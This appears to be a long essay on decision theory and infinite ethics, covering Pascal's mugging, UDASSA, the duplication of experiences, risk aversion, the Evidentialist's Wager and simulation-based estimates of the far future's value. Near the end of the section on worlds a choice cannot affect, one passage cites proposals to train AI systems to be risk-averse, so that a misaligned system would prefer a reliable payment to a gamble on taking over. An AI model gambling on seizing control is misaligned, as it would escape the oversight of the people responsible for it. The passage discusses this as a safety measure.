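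### Why the weighted total has a limit

The two programs form a single program of n + m bits, and the weights of all such programs add up to no more than 1, as complexity penalties do. Let w(s) be the weight of observer-moment s and U(s) its value. The total value is

Σ w(s) × U(s).

If every U(s) lies between −B and B, the total does too. A universe whose description takes n bits can contribute at most 2^−n × B, even if it contains 3↑↑↑3 people.

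Dai later turned against treating these weights as probabilities of being someone. In a thought experiment from 2007, reproduced in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a mad scientist has uploaded a person to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and he supports the person's family if the guess is right. Self-selection gives each copy a 91% chance of being in the universe with the 0, because that universe contains 91 of the 100 copies. But Dai would guess "no", because the family is then supported in nine of the ten universes.

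Dai (2007) concluded in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that what matters is the measure of the outcomes that depend on a decision, not the measure of the person deciding. He suggested that this measure may simply express how much one cares about each outcome. In the discussion of *Pascal's Muggle*, Christiano likewise argued that under UDT, the role of UDASSA is to help define the utility function. He preferred to call the weights part of his preferences, whereas Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid" would be an objective feature of the world.

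In the 2015 discussion, a commenter answered the worry about diminishing value by arguing that a proper use of UDT gives Tegmark's mathematical multiverse a finite capacity for human lives, counted by weight. Adding more people to a universe must eventually bring diminishing returns, because they share a limited weight. But value remains roughly linear in weighted lives, so saving two people with equal weights is twice as good as saving one, no matter how many others are already well off.

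The limit doesn't by itself settle whether to pay the stranger. Suppose ordinary universes take n bits to describe, and the passer-by's instances have a millionth of their combined weight. A universe in which a genuine stranger controls everyone takes k additional bits. If each life is worth $10 million, and both sides are measured in units of 2^−n, refusing is worth

10^−6 × $5

and paying is worth at most

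2^−k × $10 million.

Refusing is guaranteed to be better only if k is at least 41. If the stranger's story took only 30 extra bits and the whole weight of his universe were at stake, paying would be nearly 2,000 times better. The number he names still makes no difference.

### Positions that are easy to find

Yudkowsky's reality fluid spreads evenly over all the points in a causal network, whereas UDASSA gives more weight to points that short programs can find. A participant in the *Pascal's Muggle* discussion argued that this weighting brings the original problem back. If 50 bits are enough to pick out the first person to receive a genuine offer, that person has about 10^−15 of their universe's weight, which is vastly more than 1/3↑↑↑3. Someone who treats that weight as the probability of being pivotal and counts 3↑↑↑3 lives at full value should pay the mugger.

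The objection defeats that combination of beliefs and values, but it is much weaker against Christiano's version, which also applies the weights to the victims. A short description of the pivotal person makes that person's own experiences matter more, but the 3↑↑↑3 victims still share the rest of their universe's weight.

Another participant asked why the value of a single observer-moment should have a limit, since a moment might be arbitrarily blissful. Christiano conceded that utility would then be unbounded again. A moment with a weight of 2^−1000 and a value of 3↑↑↑3 would dominate the sum. An agent that cared about the number of paperclips instead of experiences would have the same problem, and Christiano suggested that it should value the measure of paperclips rather than their number. UDASSA limits how much the number of copies can add to total value, but if bliss has no limit, the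 value of each moment needs a separate one.

A critic of UDASSA has questioned the idea of weighting people by how easy they are to find. Suppose identical people are in numbered rooms and the program finds each one by room number in binary. Each digit comes from a random choice between 0, 1 and stop, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010), so the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10.

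If the weights are probabilities, someone who wakes up in either room 1 or room 2 should be 75% confident of being in room 1. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected value of $5. But if both occupants take it, they always lose $40 between them. If the weights are values instead, the bet no longer involves a mistake about probability, but the agent cares more about one person than another because of a room number, which the critic compared to caring more about people with blond hair.

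Room numbers are only an illustration. The shortest program might find people in some less arbitrary way, but nobody knows what that program is. It might select a location in space, a computation or a random member of some class of observers, and each method gives different weights. For instance, a commenter on Dai's die experiment thought the 90 duplicates wouldn't add any weight, because the program would need extra bits to specify which copy. But a program that searched by location could give each copy as much weight as the original.

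The critic did see advantages in UDASSA, which gives finite totals in infinite universes and may make it unnecessary to decide exactly how many observers there are. It may also give little weight to Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance, since locating one among random particles could take a very long program. The critic concluded that Solomonoff's prior might be a good model of ideal reasoning, but that people can mostly only guess what it implies about observers.

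Finney found some of the apparent consequences odd too. Large, slow brains get more weight than small, fast ones because they are easier to find, so moving one's mind to a tiny, fast computer could be like taking a large risk of dying. He was inclined to accept this, but he had no solution for quantum mechanics with many branches, where finding a moment among all the branches might take more bits than writing it out in full.

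### The choice of language and what it leaves out

Program lengths depend on which universal computer runs the programs. *Summary of UDASSA* points out that any two universal distributions agree to within a constant factor. One computer can imitate another by running a program of fixed length, and if that program is c bits long, the weights differ by a factor of at most about 2^c.

That helps show that the total is finite, but it helps less in deciding whether to pay. In the original example, refusing was 50 million times better than paying, and 26 bits are enough to overturn that advantage. Dai objects that there are infinitely many universal computers and no apparent reason to single one out. If the weights express values, an agent can choose a language without claiming that it is objectively correct, but two agents may then disagree about the stranger without either being mistaken.

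The universal distribution also excludes anything that no computer program can generate. Finney (2005) explains in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that Dai had raised the example of a device that solves the halting problem, which no program can solve. The distribution gives such a device zero probability, though nobody can be certain that it can't exist. Dai tried basing the weights on descriptions in set theory instead, which covers much more mathematics, but then had to choose a version of set theory. He gave up on UDASSA before he developed UDT, though he still saw it as a stepping stone to a more general theory of rationality.

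### Whether an exact duplicate adds value

Under both UDASSA and the simple total, a second copy of an experience can add value. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends what he calls Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, against Unification, the view that they have only one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

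His argument is especially strong if the universe is infinite and random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere. According to Unification, every possible pain would already exist, and nobody could add to the total. Observation would also lose its value as evidence. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few observers will measure 3.1 kelvin by mistake. Under Duplication, the mistaken experiences are much rarer than the accurate ones, but under Unification each distinct experience exists only once, so the mistaken ones are just as common as the accurate ones.

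The main published defence of Unification that Bostrom found is by Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines two duplicates lying side by side while someone exchanges their bodies bit by bit. They never seem to switch places during the process, but by the end they appear to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person occupies both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this argument concerns personal identity, and that there is one stream of experience at each end of the table whether the brains have changed places or only exchanged their matter. In *Re: Bostrom Paper* (2008), Marchal thought Bostrom's defence of Duplication valid for anyone who accepts a broadly physicalist view of the mind, but found its criteria for identical brains and experiences unclear.

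Duplication also raises the question of when one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. If someone slides an insulating sheet along the middle of every component, the two halves become separate computers that run the same program. He says the experience becomes two at this step, because neither half can now affect the other, and argues that partial insulation can produce a fractional number of experiences.

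Christiano used a similar case to argue for UDASSA. When a computer two atoms thick splits into two computers one atom thick, the total weight stays the same because the thick computer already provided two equally short ways of finding the experience. UDASSA therefore gives no moral importance to the exact moment of separation, but it makes a thick computer count for twice as much as a thin one. Dai asked whether a person on the thick computer would really be indifferent between moving to a thin one and facing a 50% chance of being shut down.

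Someone might accept that there are two experiences and still deny that the second is worth as much as the first. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* discusses a choice between keeping one of 100 identical simulations for certain and taking a 1% chance of keeping all of them. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so an agent that counts every copy equally should be indifferent. Several participants preferred to keep one for certain. One asked whether this preference came from a partial belief in Unification or from an ethical judgement that identical streams of experience don't add up in full.

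If duplicates added nothing, total value would be limited as long as human experiences have a limited size. Suppose that describing an observer-moment takes at most a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. There are then no more than 2^(8 billion) distinct moments, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The number 3↑↑4 has 3.6 trillion digits, so if someone promised that many lives, nearly all of them would have to be repeats. But the same rule would also count the passer-by's instances only once wherever their experiences were identical, and in Bostrom's infinite universe neither policy would change the total value.

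### When the number of instances is infinite

If duplicates do count and the universe is infinite, a choice that occurs with positive density occurs infinitely many times. Refusing then saves infinitely many five-dollar bills, while paying offers a tiny chance of saving infinitely many lives. Both totals are infinite, so simple addition cannot rank the policies.

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* examines several remedies, including counting only what an action causes, which may be finite even if the universe is infinite. Bostrom objects that any positive probability of affecting infinitely many places would make the expected value undefined again. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are more optimistic and argue that many theories let an agent ignore the rest of an infinite universe if it can affect only a finite part. A UDT agent with infinitely many instances cannot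 use this result directly, because its policy changes what happens in infinitely many places.

Another remedy in *Infinite Ethics* is to evaluate the combined actions of a whole class of agents instead of one agent's contribution. This is close to UDT's approach. The combined actions can make an infinite difference to the world, but comparing infinite results remains a problem.

Bostrom considers hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large quantities and can be constructed from endless sequences of ordinary numbers. He represents a world by the running totals of value across its locations. If every location has a value of 1, the totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the second location improves from 1 to 3, they become 1, 4, 5, 6 and so on. The new totals are higher by 2 from the second location on, so the improved world is better by 2, even though both worlds have infinite value.

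The same method can compare policies with infinitely many instances. Among the first N people, refusing saves about N × d × u and paying has an expected value of N × p × v, where, as before, d is the density, u is the gain to each instance, p is the probability of a pivotal position and v is the value at stake per person. N cancels from the comparison, as the finite size S did, so refusing is ahead for every large enough N when du is greater than pv.

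This depends on the order in which the agent adds up the values. Suppose a policy changes the values at successive locations by 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on. The running totals are 1, −1, 0, repeating forever, and hyperreal arithmetic can rank this policy above, below or equal to doing nothing, depending on an arbitrary mathematical choice. Bostrom proposes adding up the values inside ever-larger spheres centred on the agent, but a UDT agent has infinitely many possible centres. All these centres give the same answer if the universe looks the same on average everywhere, which is when density is well defined.

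When the size of the universe is uncertain, an infinite universe with any positive probability outweighs all the finite ones if its instances count equally. UDASSA avoids this because an infinite universe's description limits its total weight. A location very far from any natural starting point usually takes many bits to specify, so it gets very little weight, and the weights of all the locations add up to a finite amount.

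A commenter on *On infinite ethics* defended this unequal treatment with the example of a coin tossed until it lands tails. Suffering only if this takes more than 100 tosses is clearly better than suffering only if it takes fewer than 100, yet the first option involves suffering in infinitely many possible outcomes and the second in only 99. Counting outcomes is a mistake here because they have different probabilities, and the commenter thought that counting people equally might be a similar mistake. The example shows that unequal weights can be coherent, but it doesn't show that people should have them, because nothing comparable to the coin's probabilities shows that a person at a distant location matters less.

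*Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a method that compares the expected value of each option at each location separately, so it needs no such weights and no order of addition. In the original example, every person has a one-in-a-million chance of hearing the stranger's story, so a policy of paying costs each of them an expected $0.000005. Each also has a 10^−20 chance of being among the people the policy saves, which is worth $10^−13. Refusing is therefore better at every location, even if there are infinitely many. In the stranger's sealed simulation, however, the victims gain from a policy of paying and only people elsewhere lose. Paying is then better at some locations and refusing is better at others, so the agent again needs some way to weigh one infinite group against another.

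## The argument that many copies favour taking the long shot

So far, the passer-by's instances have mostly been a reason to refuse the stranger, because each one that pays loses five dollars, but instances can also win. If a vast number of people each take an independent long shot, some will almost certainly succeed, and their combined result will be close to its expected value. If one person's choice determines what all those people do, that person may have to reconsider turning down a long shot just because it will almost certainly fail.

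This is a new version of an old argument for maximising expected value. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles approaches the expected value of one of them. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that such long-run arguments fail, partly because it is unclear why the long run should matter to someone who doesn't face one. A large universe could provide the long run all at once, with each copy of the agent taking the gamble in a different place.

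### One god and many planets

Barber (2022), in *Biting the bullet on Pascal's mugging*, considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 10^−15 chance of saving 10^15 + 1 lives. The gamble has a very slightly higher expected value, 1 + 10^−15 lives, but most people would save the one. Barber then imagines a god who faces this choice on W identical planets, with independent results on each. If W is large enough, gambling everywhere will almost certainly save more lives than saving one person per planet. Barber thinks it would then be very hard to justify playing safe.

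The number of planets, W, has to be enormous. If W is 10^46, playing safe saves 10^46 lives. Gambling saves 10^31 more on average, with a standard deviation of 10^15 × √(10^46 × 10^−15), or about 3 × 10^30 lives. The expected advantage is a little over three standard deviations, so gambling has about a 99.9% chance of saving more.

A better prize makes a great difference. If each success saves 2 × 10^15 lives, 4 × 10^16 planets are enough. About 40 gambles will succeed on average, and 21 successes are enough to beat the safe option. More generally, suppose a gamble has a small probability q of success and an expected value that exceeds the safe option's by a fraction e. The number of instances needed for the same margin of safety is roughly

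W = 10(1 + e)² / (qe²).

In Barber's example, e is only 10^−15, and squaring it accounts for most of the difference between the two cases. The chance that gambling everywhere saves more lives than playing safe everywhere is as follows:

| Number of planets | Prize of 10^15 + 1 lives | Prize of 2 × 10^15 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−15 | 10^−15 |
| 10^16 | 54% | 93% |
| 4 × 10^16 | 52% | over 99.9% |
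| 10^45 | 84% | virtually 100% |
| 10^46 | 99.9% | virtually 100% |

Barber next imagines that each planet has its own local god. If gambling on every planet is better than gambling on none, there must be some number of gambles at which adding one more is an improvement. A local god who knew that exactly that many others would gamble should therefore gamble too. Barber adds that planets a god cannot affect should make no difference to what he ought to do, and concludes that he should gamble even if he is alone.

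A UDT agent doesn't need the step from one god to many, because it is already in the universal god's position of choosing a policy for every instance. This is also a problem for the common proposal to ignore very small probabilities. An agent that ignored anything below one in a trillion would disregard each instance's chance of success, but with 10^17 instances, a policy of gambling would produce about 100 successes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* describes a similar problem with time. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so whether it falls below the cutoff depends on the period used to state it.

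However, averaging favours whichever policy has the higher expected value, which in the original example was refusing, by a factor of 50 million. Averaging also works only if many instances can win the prize. The stranger claims to control the fate of everyone, and a universe can't contain a thousand people who each independently have that power. In the earlier calculation, 10^−20 was the probability that at least one instance was pivotal, so paying would almost certainly save nobody, even if 10^24 instances paid.

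### Wilkinson's argument about risk

No one coordinates the choices of people on distant planets, but an evidential agent can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that anyone who reasons this way must, in practice, maximise expected value when making moral decisions.

The argument assumes that the universe contains a vast number of people who resemble us and face choices with similar stakes and probabilities. It also assumes that good and bad effects count equally wherever they occur, and that their values add up. Under these assumptions, an agent who takes a risky option learns that many others are probably taking similar risks, so the agent should evaluate the option as if it were repeated many times. One might object that people learn about others from their own desires, before making any choice. Wilkinson replies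 that similar people also respond to their desires in similar ways, and that a person's choice is evidence of that response.

Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 1/37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves about 1.03 lives on average. One of the two standard ways to be averse to such a risk is to give additional lives diminishing utility, for example by using the square root of the number saved. The gamble then has an expected utility of √38/37, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for the safe option.

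The other is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each better outcome, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a 1/37 chance counts as 1/1,369, and the gamble is worth about 0.03.

With enough repetitions, both agents prefer the gamble. At 1,000 repetitions, the expected square root of the number of lives saved is about 31.9 for the gamble, compared with 31.6 for saving 1,000 people for certain. The risk-weighted agent needs about 16,500 repetitions, although Wilkinson suggests that 1,000 are enough. This agent squares the probabilities, which means it values the gamble at the average number of lives saved in the worse of two independent runs. With 1,000 repetitions, that average is about 917, which is less than the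 1,000 saved for certain.

For any finite number of repetitions, some agents are risk-averse enough to still choose the safe option. Repetition also can't decide between options with equal expected values, and some forms of risk aversion favour the safe option no matter how many repetitions there are. Wilkinson therefore concedes that the argument doesn't establish complete risk neutrality in a finite universe.

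The result is stronger in an infinite universe. Wilkinson compares the two options by adding up their values inside a region that grows without limit. If the gambles are independent, then with probability 1 the option with the higher expected value will eventually have the higher total and keep it, wherever the region starts. The agent is then choosing between a better outcome and a worse one, without risk.

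The agent need not be certain that the universe is infinite. Wilkinson thinks even a probability of 0.01 or 0.001 is enough, because the long shot then offers a chance of an infinite gain in exchange for a finite loss. Wilkinson acknowledges that bounded utility could block this step by limiting the value of an infinite gain, but considers the required attitude to risk extreme. Someone who has already accepted bounded utility to avoid Christiano's contradictions may not find it extreme.

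People who tend to do the opposite of the agent would weaken the argument. Wilkinson expects them to be a minority, since the people we know are more often like us than opposed to us. If a fraction m of the group does the opposite, the expected advantage of the better option is multiplied by 1 − 2m.

UDT needs fewer of these assumptions, because a policy applies to every instance of the agent whether or not one choice is evidence of another. But instances may be much rarer than people who are broadly similar, so there may be far fewer gambles to average over. Averaging also makes no difference to a UDT agent that simply adds up lives, because the expected total is the same whether or not the gambles are independent. The argument matters to a UDT agent only if its utility function makes it averse to risk over the total.

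### Gambles that succeed or fail together

A 10^−15 chance of success can arise in two ways. Each planet might have its own lottery machine, which pays out once in 10^15 draws. Or the agent might doubt that anyone who makes such offers has the power to keep them. In the second case, every instance depends on whether the offers are genuine, so the gambles either all succeed or all fail. The chance that gambling saves more lives is then 10^−15, whether there is one instance or 10^46.

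Mixed cases are more realistic. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that such offers are ever genuine, and that if they are, each has an independent 10^−9 chance of succeeding. Each instance still has a 10^−15 chance of success. If 10^46 instances play safe, they save 10^46 people. If they all gamble, they have a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of saving nobody and a one-in-a-million chance of saving about 10^52 people. Adding instances makes the result more predictable if the offers are sometimes genuine, but doesn't make it more likely that they are. The standard deviation of the average number of lives saved per instance falls as the number of instances grows, but never below about 1,000.

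This matters greatly to a risk-averse agent. Suppose it values the square root of the total number of lives saved, and each success saves 2 × 10^15. If the gambles are independent, 10^15 instances are enough for it to prefer gambling everywhere to gambling nowhere. If the gambles all depend on one fact, its best policy is to randomise so that only about 1.5 in every 10^15 instances gamble, however large the universe is.

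Wilkinson acknowledges that results in different places are not fully independent, because someone who takes a risk and succeeds may learn that the strategy generally works. A version of the law of large numbers covers such cases, but it requires the variance to be limited and the link between two outcomes to fade to nothing as the distance between them grows. Wilkinson finds this plausible, because the result of a rescue here reveals little about the results of rescues in distant galaxies. That seems right when the uncertainty is about local currents or weather. But the questions of whether this world is a simulation and whether physics allows anyone to have the stranger's powers may have the same answers everywhere, in which case the link doesn't fade with distance and the theorem doesn't apply.

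The Presumptuous Philosopher's bet, which Armstrong also analyses in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), has the same structure. The philosophers are all betting on the size of the universe they share, so they all win or all lose, and having more philosophers increases the total amount at stake without reducing the risk.

In the UDT formula, facts of this kind distinguish one possible world from another. The agent can use the law of large numbers to average over the instances within a world, but still has to weigh the worlds by their prior probabilities. Someone who believes that every possible world exists might reply that the weights measure how much one cares about each world, as Dai suggested. The offers would then be genuine in some real worlds and false in others, and the weighted total would no longer be uncertain. But this reply requires something like Tegmark's mathematical multiverse,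 not just a very large universe.

### Worlds that a choice cannot affect

Barber's last step, from a god among many to a god who is alone, relies on the principle that a god should ignore planets he can't affect. The same principle can lead to the opposite conclusion. If a god who is alone should save the one life, then every local god should do so too, even though together they will almost certainly save fewer lives than if they all gambled. A person who would play safe alone must therefore either let distant planets matter or accept a group policy that is almost certain to do worse.

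Letting remote events affect such choices has strange consequences. Suppose an altruist values the square root of the total number of lives saved anywhere, and can either save one person or take a 1/37 chance of saving 38. If nobody else has been saved, saving the one is much better. But once about 330 others have been saved, the gamble is better, because each additional life then adds almost the same utility. Those 330 could have been saved in another galaxy or thousands of years ago. Wilkinson (2022, *In defense of fanaticism*) counts this dependence on remote events, including those in ancient Egypt, among the costs of refusing to let tiny chances of enormous value dominate.

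Constant absolute risk aversion avoids this. It gives an amount x the utility −e^(−αx), where a larger α means greater caution. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this function with α = 0.01 per dollar to train language models to be cautious about resources. An agent with these preferences values a 50% chance of $100 the same as about $38 for certain, so it would choose a guaranteed $40 over the gamble.

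Repetition also never helps in this case. This agent values a thousand independent coin flips for $100 each at 1,000 times the value of one flip, or about $38,000, so it would rather have a guaranteed $40,000. But the flips would pay about $50,000, and the chance of their paying less than $40,000 is below one in a billion. An agent can ignore background wealth and remain averse to risk, but it must then turn down gambles that are almost certain to leave it better off.

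Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends giving AI systems these risk-averse preferences, so that a misaligned system would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over. It does not claim that they are the right preferences for an altruist choosing how many lives to save.

Planets with instances are relevant to a UDT agent, contrary to Barber's description, because the agent's policy determines what the gods there do, even though a local god's action has no causal effect on them. If a planet has no instances, an agent that adds up values can ignore it, but an agent that values the square root of the total can't ignore it.

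### The Evidentialist's Wager

Copies elsewhere provide a long run only for someone who counts their choices along with her own, which causal decision theory doesn't do. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2020) argue that an altruist who is unsure whether to count these choices should usually act as if they count, even if she thinks causal theory is probably right. Similar people elsewhere raise the stakes under evidential theory but not under causal theory, so she has more to lose by ignoring their choices than by counting them.

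The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is 99% reliable expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Under evidential decision theory, taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives. Under causal decision theory, taking both is better by one life, because the contents of B are already fixed.

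Suppose the agent gives evidential theory a probability of only 1%. Evidential theory's weighted advantage is then 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, compared with 0.99 for causal theory, so the evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times as high to reverse the decision. The agent's own choice accounts for 1 of that 11.25, and other people's choices have to account for the remaining 10.25. If her choice makes each of them just 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives, so needing 1,025 people is not a demanding condition.

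The argument depends on hedging between theories of rational choice. MacAskill and colleagues support such hedging with several cases. In one, a book from the future explains which theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. If an agent simply ought to follow the true theory, she has no reason to buy the book, since under each theory she should make her choice and keep the $5. But refusing to buy it seems reckless when lives are at stake. A rule for hedging is itself a theory of choice, though, and someone unsure about it might need another rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a major unsolved problem and assume it has a solution.

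They also assume that the two theories share one scale of value, because the theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good outcomes are. Correlated choices don't always raise the stakes for evidential theory. In one case, an agent chooses between taking one box and taking both, with the money going to a good charity. An evil twin makes the same choice with half as much money, which goes to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. Taking both boxes is still better by $10,000 on causal theory, but on evidential theory the twin reduces the advantage of taking one box from $9,600 to $4,800.

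If good and evil twins were equally common and had equal stakes, their effects would cancel. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance is very unlikely, but an agent who had no idea which group was larger would still expect the effects to cancel. Their more helpful argument is that an agent should expect others to resemble her unless she has reason to think she is special.

The wager extends to functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that also recognises non-causal links between decisions. Someone unsure whether causal theory or UDT is correct would therefore have a similar reason to follow UDT. But following UDT means counting the instances, which may favour the safe option. In the earlier universe of 10^30 people, a causal agent who applied no leverage penalty would value paying the stranger at $10^17, while a UDT agent would value refusing at $5 × 10^24. If the passer-by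 gives UDT a probability of 1%, its weighted stakes are $5 × 10^22, about 500,000 times those of causal theory, so she should refuse if she hedges between the theories. She would pay only if she gave UDT a probability below about 1 in 50 million.

A critic of long shots may distrust the wager for the same reason as the stranger's offer, since both let high stakes compensate for a low probability. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes a general objection to assigning a modest probability to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence and then using the high stakes to justify acting on it. One can nearly always name another unlikely claim with high stakes, as critics of Pascal's Wager did by naming other gods. A 1% credence in evidential theory is easier to defend, since the theory has informed supporters and published arguments. But in an infinite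 universe, MacAskill and colleagues' method lets any credence above zero determine the choice. If a person refuses the stranger because she thinks no prize should make up for a sufficiently small probability, she has the same reason to reject the wager when her credence is that small.

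## Simulated copies: help in the short run or influence over larger worlds

The numbers in the stranger's story are invented, but an altruist choosing between helping people and animals alive today and trying to improve the distant future faces a similar comparison with real quantities. Tomasik (2016) tries to estimate these quantities in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. He opens with a question from the LessWrong user steven0461, who asked whether there is more value in controlling structures that probably exist many times in a vast universe or in a minute probability of controlling all of it. Here the structures are people on Earth, and most copies of them may be in computer simulations.

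Tomasik's "future fanaticism" is the view that short-run help hardly matters except through its effects on the far future, because the far future is so large. He thinks he held roughly this view from about 2006 to 2013. By one of Bostrom's estimates, about 10^52 people might one day descend from life on Earth, so even a tiny chance of improving their lives seems to outweigh anything one could do for the billions alive now.

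### The simulation argument

Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours fail to reach the stage at which they could simulate conscious people in large numbers, nearly all that reach it choose not to simulate people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. An advanced civilisation would have so much computing power that a small share of it could produce far more simulated people than ever lived in the original history. Someone who can't tell whether they are simulated should then expect to be in the larger group. In *Summary*, an overview of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, Harris notes that this reasoning is only as strong as one's belief that simulated people outnumber the rest.

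Hanson concluded that if few simulations last through all of human history, people should care less about humanity's future and live more for today. Tomasik also reports the opposite advice, from Michael Vassar. A man who believes he is Napoleon should act as Napoleon would, even if everyone else with that belief is a psychiatric patient, because his choices will have enormous effects if he is right. This advice favors acting on the small chance of being outside a simulation, but it leaves out whatever good the patients could do for one another.

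### Counting the help in every copy

Suppose an advanced civilisation's future contains T years of sentient life, most of it in computers. Tomasik weights these years by the complexity of the mental life in them, so that a year of a typical human life counts as one. A fraction F of the total goes to simulations of whole planets at about our stage of history, and each simulation uses y years. For every real world like ours, there are then

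FT/y

simulated ones.

Most of these simulations probably stop early. The same computing power can run many short simulations or one long one, and simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take at least a planet-sized computer. An agent that chooses for all its copies can still help the beings in a short simulation. If that help is worth s in each one, the total is sFT/y. Trying to shape the far future achieves nothing in a simulation that has no far future. In the unsimulated world, it is worth g for each year of life to come, or gT. The long run is therefore more important than the short run by a factor of

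gT ÷ (sFT/y) = gy/(Fs).

T cancels because a larger future contains more to influence, but also more copies of the people deciding whether to influence it. The size of the universe likewise canceled in the comparison between keeping five dollars and paying the stranger.

The full formula adds the unsimulated world to the FT/y simulated ones, but this addition matters only if F is about as small as y/T. Tomasik derives the formula for a universe with many civilisations, human and alien. He assumes that together they simulate each kind of world in proportion to how often it really occurs.

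In Tomasik's version, s and y both equal the amount of sentient life on Earth over the next century or two, so they cancel too, leaving g/F. He estimates g from two factors, the first of which is 10^4, to account for the greater intensity of future experiences and the greater control people may have over them. If only 0.01% of future life were 10^8 times as intense as life on Earth, the average would be about 10^4 times as intense.

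The second factor is 10^−3, because the far future is harder to influence. A person might be 75% confident that an action will reduce suffering in the short run, which is 50 percentage points more than the chance that it will increase suffering. For the far future, Tomasik's confidence is more like 53%, a margin of 6 points, and he rounds the ratio of the two margins to 10. The remaining factor of 100 accounts for the possibility that later generations, or the systems they build, will override what people do now. Multiplying 10^4 by 10^−3 gives g = 10.

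To estimate F, Tomasik guesses that about 10^−4 of all sentient years will be spent in simulations of ancestors. This could represent a 0.05% chance that our descendants devote 20% of sentient years to such simulations. He assumes 1% of those simulations cover the period just before a civilisation spreads into space, so F is 10^−6. The ratio is then 10 ÷ 10^−6, or 10 million to one in favour of the far future.

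Without simulations, the ratio would be far higher. If ten billion people live on Earth for the next century, the short run contains 10^12 years of human life. If the future contains 10^42 years, influencing it is worth 10 × 10^42 ÷ 10^12, or 10^31, times as much as helping in the short run. With F at 10^−6, there are 10^24 simulated Earths, and the far future's advantage falls to 10^7. A future of 10^52 years would contain 10^34 simulated Earths, and the advantage would still be 10^7.

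Tomasik concludes that the far future will probably still come out ahead, but by much less than a fanatic would have thought. He favours a mixture of short-run work, long-run work and research into how the two compare. His own figures favour the far future more strongly than this suggests. F can't exceed 1, so if g is 10, the far future comes out ahead by a factor of at least 10 however many simulations there are. Short-run help can come out ahead only if g is smaller than F. An earlier version of the calculation, in a LessWrong comment, used 100 for intensity, a millionth for the difficulty of influencing the future and 10^−4 for F, which makes the two options exactly equal. Both sets of figures are guesses, and they differ by a factor of 10 million.

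### One copy or all of them

Tomasik gets the same ratio from the self-sampling assumption and causal decision theory. Suppose there is one real Earth and three simulated ones, and an average civilisation's future contains 6.5 times as much life as the Earth does in the short run. A person who thinks of herself as one random inhabitant has a 1/4 chance of being able to influence that future, so the ratio is 6.5g/4, or about 1.6g. If she thinks of herself as all four copies, she can certainly influence it, but she also helps four Earths in the short run, so the ratio is again 6.5g/4.

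The methods give different answers once F is uncertain. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody will ever simulate a world like ours and a 1% chance that F is 10^−6, with the future still at 10^42 years. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person is at least 99% likely to be on a real Earth, so the far future's advantage is back to about 10^31. People often defend future fanaticism this way, arguing that there is a reasonable chance we are not in a simulation and that the stakes in that case are so high that nothing else matters.

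Tomasik answers that the defence works only for someone who counts a single copy. An agent that chooses for all its copies expects 1% of 10^24 simulated Earths, or 10^22. Its short-run help is worth 10^34 and its influence over the future about 10^43, so influencing the future is better by a factor of 10^9. Being 99% sure that there are no simulations makes this factor only 100 times larger. A causal agent that used the self-indication assumption would also arrive at 10^9, since it would think itself much more likely to exist if there were many simulations.

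Someone who counts only one copy needs to be almost certain that she is in a simulation before short-run help can compete with influence over larger worlds, whereas an updateless agent, who counts all her copies, needs only a modest probability that many simulations exist.

### How small the fraction might be

The most common criticism of the estimate is that F is far below 10^−6. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic considered a future of 10^30 years and an F of 10^−16, which would mean that saving one life saves 10^14 copies of the same person, but doubted that there would be so many. If the future is 10^30 times as large as the present century, its inhabitants have 10^30 times as much to simulate, and perhaps almost none of it resembles the twenty-first century. The number of copies might then be close to one, in which case T no longer cancels and the advantage of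 the far future grows with its size.

Another participant thought that F was too uncertain to estimate. Most of the characters people have simulated so far are in video games such as World of Warcraft and StarCraft. A zergling, a small fighter in StarCraft, could learn very little about its players' motives by looking around. Humans may be no better able to guess what their simulators want. Players also prefer battles to office work, so someone who types at a desk all day seems unlikely to be simulated.

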